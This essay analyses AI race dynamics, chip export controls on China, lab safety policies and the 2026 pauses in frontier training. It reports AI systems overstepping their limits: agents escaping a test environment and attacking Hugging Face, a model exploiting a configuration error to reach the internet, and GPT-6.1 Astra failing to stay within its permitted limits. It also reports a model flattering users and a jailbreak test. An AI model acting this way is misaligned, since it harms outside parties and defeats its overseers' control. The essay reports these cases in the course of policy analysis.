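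Some of the instructions in the memo could still affect safety. A chatbot that answers a wider range of questions refuses less often, which may remove needless caution or useful caution. The Journal also reported that Altman wanted the company to make better use of signals from users. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and it partly blamed the weight it had given to users' ratings. Rushing to increase engagement could bring that problem back even if the formal tests stayed the same.

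Google's managers had declared their own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to speed up its ethics reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. No Chinese lab was close at the time. In a race model, a company openly accepts more risk because a domestic rival has got ahead, and Google's plan fits that pattern better than anything reported about GPT-5.2.

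### How far the two episodes can be compared

OpenAI reacted quickly to both rivals, but its documented reaction to Gemini 3 was larger. After R1, Altman made a public promise that had few traceable results. After Gemini 3, OpenAI postponed several products, reassigned staff and may have brought a release forward. This difference would be expected if a lab cares mainly about its nearest competitor. But these are only two cases, both centred on one company, and OpenAI may be unusually sensitive to Google because both want to be the assistant that most people open first.

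The shocks also differed in ways unrelated to nationality. Gemini 3 was better than OpenAI's models, while R1 was about as good as o1 and much cheaper. By late 2025 OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over the following years, so losing users to Google would have alarmed its investors even if nobody at the company had thought of AI as a race. Much of what outsiders know about the code red comes from a leaked memo, and executives write such memos to make employees work harder. When GPT-5.2 came out, Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared.

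A Chinese rival may matter more than these cases suggest because it presses on every American lab at once. Gemini 3 hurt OpenAI but helped Google, whereas R1 raised doubts about the whole industry's prices and spending plans, and any company in the world could download and sell its weights. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, likewise sees China's advances as intensifying pressure on American rivals in general. If that pressure makes every lab hurry a little, the combined effect could exceed that of one lab's strong reaction to Google, but it would be much harder to see in any one company's release dates.

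This pressure has probably grown since 2025. Cloutier and colleagues contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, Chinese models from the summer of 2026 that can do many of the coding tasks Anthropic earns its money from. On Epoch's June 2026 scores, Google and Meta had a Chinese company directly behind them. A Chinese release could well alarm either company as Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, and denying China chips would then ease the pressure from a close competitor. In the original Armstrong race only the winner's safety counts, so easing that pressure would change little while OpenAI and Anthropic are in front. If any lab's system could cause a disaster, the precautions that Google and Meta take matter as well.

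R1 may also have affected safety through its influence on federal policy. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead to be narrow and shrinking, and in the same submission asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws. A government that accepts this argument is less likely to impose common safety rules, and without such rules each lab sets its safety level by watching the others. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that many people in Washington are still reacting to the DeepSeek shock, and that fear of China drives their decisions more than any measured gap. If so, a longer national lead would do little to ease the labs' rivalry until officials believed in it. By Qian's account, more than a year of benchmark results showing China months behind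 has not persuaded them.

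## The argument that an American lead buys time for safety

Among the American labs, Anthropic has been the most outspoken supporter of chip denial, partly on the grounds that a long lead over China would leave room for caution. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei answered people who took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) contrasts a future in which the United States keeps China well behind with one in which the two are nearly level.

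### The argument step by step

Neither text sets out the safety argument in full, but put together it runs roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, and the work that would prevent one takes time.
2. Computing power is the main ingredient of powerful AI, and China can't make enough advanced chips itself, so denying it American chips lengthens the national lead.
3. When Chinese labs are close behind, American labs rush their releases and Washington hesitates to regulate them.
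4. The slack premise: when Chinese labs are far behind, each American lab can afford to go more slowly, and will use some of that room for safety.
5. So denying chips to China makes AI safer.

The 2025 essay supports only the step about chips. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that "multiple companies" in America would have that many chips, but not whether China would. If it did, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while. He didn't suggest that they would use that time to be careful.

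In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that democracies with a clear lead in AI might "spend" part of it on improving interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, before they built truly powerful AI. He thought that even one year could make the difference. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected no slowdown.

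In *2028*, Anthropic writes that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, private firms in both countries are "likely to feel more pressure to release new models and products faster", without prudent testing beforehand. Governments might then avoid making rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks America could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, ending Chinese labs' use of data centres abroad, and preventing distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one).

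### What supports the slack premise

A close Chinese lab may well add to the pressure on American labs, but it doesn't follow that a lead over China would give them slack. Widening the lead changes little if, as in the Armstrong race, each lab mostly responds to a nearer American competitor. Anthropic's passage on pressure doesn't mention competition among American labs or give an example of a lead over China slowing an American lab down.

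In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, the only labs at the frontier are a few American ones, 12 to 24 months ahead of China and pulling further away. These labs still compete with each other. They keep releasing far stronger models, and Anthropic doesn't describe any of them holding back. Democracies use the "breathing room" from this lead to set rules and norms, but none of the paper's three recommendations (tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and help for American AI exports) would place a safety rule on an American lab.

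Amodei's essay on DeepSeek even contains a reason to doubt the slack premise. He explains that when a new idea makes training cheaper, companies don't keep the savings but train a smarter model for the same money or more, because smarter models are worth so much. He is writing about money, but a lab that turns every saving into capability could easily do the same with the time it gains when a Chinese rival falls back.

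The claim about governments is more plausible, since an official who doesn't fear losing to China has one less reason to oppose safety rules. Recent history gives it only limited support. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that made developers report their safety tests. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and the stock market reacted a week later. Washington was therefore already loosening its rules when the American lead still looked comfortable. But officials were worried about China before R1, so the timing doesn't show what they would do with a two-year lead.

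Amodei has since offered a better version of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he again proposed denying chips to autocracies to gain a buffer, and added that laws and industry standards could deal with the race between companies inside democracies. In September 2026 he went further and called for the labs to coordinate their pace. This version replaces the slack premise with the premise that someone will bind all the American labs at once.

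Suppose that two American labs are seven weeks apart and China is 18 months behind the leader. If the leading lab delays a model by six months on its own, its American rival overtakes it more than four months before the delayed release. If both labs delay by six months, the leader still releases seven weeks before its rival, and the United States is still a year ahead of China. The national lead therefore allows a joint delay but not a solitary one. On this version of the argument, denying China chips provides the time and a common rule makes the labs use it, so denial without the rule may not improve safety at all.

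### The case for controls without the slack premise

Most of Anthropic's case for chip denial doesn't depend on how American labs would behave. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic fears that AI could remove this limit on repression. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric records on a large scale. Anthropic also makes a military argument, writing that the Chinese army has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It asks what would have happened if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help.

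Amodei gives the military reason the most weight. In the 2025 essay, he aims to keep China from military dominance, and he says in a footnote that he doesn't want to deny anyone the benefits of AI in science and medicine. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he later compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would race each other just as hard without competition from China.

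The military case for a lead conflicts with the hope of using it for safety. Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. Anthropic likewise expects an advantage in computing power to compound, since more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. But a lead doesn't compound while the leaders wait instead of building on it. With a 24-month lead, America could spend some of the time on safety and still build on its lead, but with the four to nine months that most estimates gave for 2025 and 2026, it would largely have to choose.

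The claim that Chinese labs take fewer precautions supports denial on safety grounds even without the slack premise. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the remaining safeguards. If any lab's system can cause a disaster, holding back less cautious labs reduces the risk whatever the Americans do. This argument is stronger than the one about time, although a refusal test measures protection against misuse and is weak evidence of whether a lab could control a far more capable system.

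### Whose lead counts in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic has also written down what it would do if it had a lead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under the original 2023 wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures couldn't keep up.

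Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on all developers and no single one can reduce it much by stopping. If one paused while the others went on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. The argument closely resembles the one about China in *2028*, except that the competitor can be any company in any country.

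Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises that depend on its competitors. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps them as first published in February. If Anthropic is ahead and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it promises to delay development and release for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with comparable models can make a strong case for their own safety, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if it has to.

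None of these promises refers to a competitor's nationality, so the relevant lead is the company's. The national lead still matters indirectly, as the cases show. In the table, "careless" describes a lab that has a comparable model but can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

| American rivals | A careless Chinese lab is close | Chinese labs are far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Close and careless | No promise to delay | No promise to delay |
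| Close and careful | No promise to delay | Delay if Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs |
| Far behind | No promise to delay | Delay until the case for safety is strong, while the lead lasts |

Chip denial moves Anthropic from the middle column to the right-hand one. This changes nothing if its American rivals are close and careless, but in the other two rows Anthropic goes from making no promise to making one. With OpenAI and Anthropic practically level in mid-2026, the bottom row is far off. The realistic way to get a promise is through the middle row, where Chinese labs are well behind and every close American lab can show that its systems are safe. Similarly, in the Armstrong race with three labs, denial and less rivalry at home each had more effect when combined.

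The promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell, which is unsurprising when labs keep finished models private for months.

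*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a dangerous capability triggered costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached one. The new promises may create a similar temptation, because a company that must wait only while it believes it is well ahead has a reason to believe its rivals are close.

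People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The earlier policy was not wholly unconditional, since a footnote let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a reckless competitor reached the same capabilities. Anthropic can also still pause whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers asked, and the July edition adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases outside its promises. But competitors can infer very little about what a company will do if it only keeps the option of pausing, and an agreement among labs would need firmer assurances.

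### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if a careless rival builds or releases a dangerous system. To avoid a "race to the bottom", OpenAI must still keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information that supports this claim.

Anthropic's promises depend on how far behind its competitors are, while OpenAI's clause depends on whether a careless competitor has reached a dangerous capability at all. A developer that is a year behind can still trigger OpenAI's clause once it reaches that capability, and OpenAI may then lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. If every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful lab with a dangerous system could set the standard for all of them.

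Chip denial fits this clause better than it fits the slack premise. If the least careful developer is Chinese, denial delays its reaching a dangerous capability, and in the meantime American labs have one less excuse to lower their safeguards. The figures on refusals suggest that it could well be Chinese, though a careless American release would also trigger the clause. The wording of the clause may also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it.

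### Who is willing to spend the lead

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, separates the two kinds of lead more clearly than either company does. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) is about the danger that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He sorts the possible responses by how much political will they need:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
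|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, through a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes lead time for American companies a top security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, without serious government help | Two to nine months |
| D | A few dozen people at most inside companies that mostly don't take the danger seriously | Very little |

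The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is as long as Plan B's, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* belongs to Plan C, in which a company decides alone how much of its own lead to give up. The argument for chip denial tends to conflate the two plans. Denial can lengthen the lead available to a government, but a company can use only its own. If Washington tightens chip controls while the labs keep racing each other, the United States could have Plan B's long lead with Plan D's precautions.

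In Plan C, Greenblatt measures the leading company's lead against companies that are less willing to make sacrifices for safety, so an equally careful rival doesn't count. The two-to-nine-month range is therefore less optimistic than it seems when compared with the seven weeks that the median top model has held first place. If OpenAI and Anthropic both took the danger seriously enough, each could slow down without fearing the other. The next company that worried them might then be Google, Meta or a Chinese lab, and denial would help only if it were a Chinese lab.

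### Objections to the race itself

Some critics reject the argument because they doubt that America is in the race it describes. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race can do harm even if no race is happening, since it makes caution look like losing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh finds little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and argues that the claim that it was helps people who want less safety regulation in America. OpenAI's appeal to DeepSeek in arguing against U.S. state laws fits this account well.

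Anthropic fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism less neatly, since it has asked for some safety rules as well as chip controls. But its proposals would also help its business, because a crackdown on distillation would protect its products from cheaper Chinese models. A commercial motive doesn't make an argument false, and the fears about repression and cyberattacks could be justified even if the Chinese government isn't pursuing superintelligence. The criticism is a stronger objection to the premise that a lead creates slack for safety. If companies talk about China mainly to resist rules, they can keep doing so however far behind China falls.

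The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose the Race with China* (2025) that safety rules would use up little of the American lead. He estimates that the rules then under discussion would add only about 1% to the cost of training a model, which would barely reduce a large American advantage in computing power. Selling advanced chips to China, he argues, would reduce the lead far more. Figures in *2028* support him. Anthropic cites a study there in which stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. A 1% increase in training costs would reduce that advantage to the equivalent of about 10.9 times. Even if American labs gave a quarter of their computing power to safety and Chinese labs gave none, the Americans would still have about eight times as much left for everything else.

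If Alexander is right, American AI companies don't need a longer lead to publish safety plans, allow outside tests and report accidents. The lead matters only for precautions that take months, such as waiting for better ways to look inside a model. Amodei had that kind of precaution in mind when he wrote of spending a year, so his argument is strongest for the delays that companies find hardest to make alone.

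Sources also disagree about whether denial makes an agreement with China more likely. Anthropic writes that safety talks have the best prospects when America has a large advantage, because the advantage gives it influence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues instead that America's aggressive approach risks conflict and undermines progress towards a global safety framework. Roussel and colleagues' model of two states gives the critics some support, since the state that falls further behind must fear catastrophe more before it will agree to pause. But the model leaves out what the leader could offer in return for a pause, such as access to chips. Anthropic's claim about influence depends on Washington being willing to make such offers, and *2028* doesn't propose any.

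## The pauses of 2026 and the plan to slow American labs together

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or postponed some of their work on new models while their rivals kept releasing theirs. Competition between American labs therefore does not rule out restraint completely. Several leaders of these labs then asked for a slowdown that would cover all of the labs at once, and Amodei wanted it in addition to tighter chip controls.

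### What each lab stopped

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause didn't halt all research. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August.

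OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra, its next flagship model, because Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws,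 which OpenAI fixed. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day, so the halt had little visible effect on its products. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a bigger delay, in which Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers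 intend. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. Smaller research projects continued.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

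Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). News reports from the Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Reuters and 9to5Google give the dates of the earlier releases in this table:

| What the lab held back | When | What its rivals released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of its next models | Two weeks after the July incident, and until 28 August for the largest run | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10 August), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
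| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | Other Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January or later | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

### Incidents, leads and the cost of stopping

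OpenAI's two training pauses each followed an incident. Its August statement attributes the slowdown to the July attack and the evidence about Astra's cyber abilities, and mentions no American or Chinese competitor. After an incident, even a lab that cares only about itself has good reasons to stop. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and needed to repair its research systems before it could rely on them again. These pauses are weak evidence of how a lab would respond to a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

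Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because the company was acting on a risk rather than responding to a failure. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible worry about one, had caused the delay. The July attack probably still influenced him, since he had written in September that every leading lab should act as if the attack had happened to them.

The November delay is also hard to explain by a comfortable lead. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, since leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month company lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of the national lead. A longer national lead would reduce the share of it lost to a delay, but a lab would still lose as much ground to its American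 rivals. Anthropic delayed anyway, so close American rivals don't rule out restraint altogether.

Meta was well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's June scores, so it had no lead of its own to use up. In the Armstrong race, a losing team loses nothing by being cautious. Real companies lose sales when they delay a product, but a company in fourth place may still have less to lose from a delay than one competing for first.

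The race models also predict some restraint. Under the D/e rule, the number of weeks a leader can spend on precautions is its lead in weeks divided by the runner-up's enmity. The median top model stays in first place for about seven weeks. At the highest possible enmity, a lab with a lead that long could spend up to seven weeks on precautions, and Anthropic spent at least six. The comparison is loose, because the formula covers all of a lab's precautions and not just one delay, and Anthropic may not have been in the lead. A lab with a seven-week lead that waited six months would be much harder to fit into the model, because its runner-up would have to mind losing only about a quarter as much as it minded a disaster.

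The pauses took computing power and staff as well as time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, though the shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption.

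Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants Congress to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading lab, about four to six times as long. The gap between what Anthropic will do alone and what it wants everyone to do is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution, although a company might reasonably begin with a short trial for other reasons.

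OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from its own pause in September. In *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), the company cites the competitive disadvantage of stopping as a reason for common standards, and argues that a lab that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same.

Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's pauses, so it could have been partly imitation. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can depend on the other's. But Google kept releasing models, so if restraint spread from OpenAI, it didn't reach every lab.

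### From a letter to a law

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signers, who included co-founders and chief scientists, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

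On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned this idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought that calls to slow AI in 2023 had made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He came to support a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the July attack made him fear that a more capable swarm of agents with similar goals could do catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

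His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and find ways to check that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second step deals directly with rivalry among American labs, and it is the one Anthropic can't take alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things labs could limit together: how much computing power they use in training, how they structure training runs, and how far they use AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints, requiring a model with a particular dangerous ability to pass particular tests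 before anyone developed it further.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

The White House's own answer was a milder, voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments concern oversight rather than the speed of development, and no court can enforce them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but thinks that a single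 company breaking its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore asked Congress for a law. He proposed five principles:

- Labs assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block a model's release, training or internal use.
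- Embedded evaluators work inside every leading lab.
- Labs wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to develop its successor.
- Regulators can stop training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Besides giving researchers time to study a new model, the waiting period could narrow the lead of the first lab to automate its own research, because that lab would have to wait before using its best model that way. The other American labs would then lose less by coming second. A Chinese lab outside the rule could still try to pull ahead, so the waiting period would reduce enmity among American labs more than it reduced China's.

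On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each one. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Altman and Brockman would rather many companies succeed than one win alone. If the other labs believed this, they would expect to lose less by coming second.

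The main difference between the two plans is that Amodei's would set the limits by law, while OpenAI's would have the labs agree on them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't specify who would check that labs respect the thresholds or what would happen if one didn't. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Each lab's figure also comes from its private code, so outsiders can't check it. An agreement requires labs to be able to see whether the others are holding back, and perplexity doesn't yet allow that.

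The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts they would constrain labs much. Labs could write risk reports that satisfy the rules without revealing much, and they haven't given embedded evaluators quite the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Congress also had no finished text for the new limits. In October, after the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to some congressional offices, the company's head of federal affairs said the pacing ideas were too new to have been turned into legal language. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, criticised that draft for overriding state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave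 states free to go further.

### Chip controls and domestic rules together

The plan keeps chip denial alongside these steps. In his November essay, Amodei restates the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres outside China. He supports three bills that would tighten the controls, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. When he published the essay, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add the bills to the annual defence bill.

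According to InfoCom, his reason is that tighter controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to develop their models more carefully. This is the slack premise again, but he also wants a legal speed limit, which he wouldn't need if he thought a longer lead over China would slow American labs down by itself. So he is treating rivalry among American labs as a separate problem that needs its own remedy.

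Combining export rules with domestic rules would work best if the domestic rules came first or at the same time. The opposite order is quite possible, because Congress had export bills ready for the defence bill while the domestic limits were still an outline. The United States would then have a longer lead over other countries, but its labs would race each other as before.

### Why the labs can't simply agree

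American antitrust law makes it risky for rival companies to act as one player. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever their purpose.

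Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal among competitors to produce less or more slowly. If the court ruled it per se illegal, probably no safety argument would save it. The labs would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, but each would then be free to race.

The labs also lack official guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Trump administration opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July. A 2014 policy statement says companies can generally share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

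Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and in a footnote he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes his request as narrow. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

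Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the biggest companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

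They may well be right about sharing test methods or warnings, but that doesn't settle whether labs may agree to go slower. The way the labs have described their plan may also have hurt them. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says they could have stressed joint safety procedures and presented slower releases as a mere consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, is more sympathetic. He argues that agreements which prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, and that the law protects them as restraints that support a legitimate collaboration.

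Shared safety standards can also cause legal trouble. Roger Alford, a law professor and former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns that labs could face accusations of fixing quality if they agreed not to adopt certain safety measures. The European Commission fined carmakers roughly a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A shared standard for AI would have to be a minimum that each lab remained free to exceed.

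Four subscribers to the labs' chatbots have already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and Google. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They trace the alleged agreement to the July letter. To win, they would have to prove an agreement between the companies themselves, but Axios describes the letter's signatories as employees asking the government to act. The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down, but they don't want the companies to arrange it privately.

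A federal law would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same legal limit haven't made an agreement with each other. Amodei's November plan has this advantage over his own second step and OpenAI's thresholds. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work on safety assurances. That is true of evaluators and tests but doubtful for joint limits on pace.

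### What a slowdown would do to the gap with China

The most common objection to slowing American labs is that China would catch up. ChinaTalk estimates the effect of two kinds of slowdown and concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead under either, even without an agreement with China.

The estimate depends on how much Chinese labs gain by following American ones, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, cheap copies of training data, published ideas and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Judging by how AI has improved with computing power in the past, this should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks distillation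 closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months.

In the first scenario, the government limits what labs can use, such as by capping their computing power or their use of AI in AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to remove a substantial part of the American lead but not all of it. IFP's figures allow a rough check. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. The lead would shrink by about six weeks if every American lab diverted a quarter of its computing power to safety, and by about 3.3 months if every lab diverted half. In the second case, the lead left after distillation would be 3.3 months if distillation still erased 6.5 months, or about 4.9 months if it erased half of the smaller lead.

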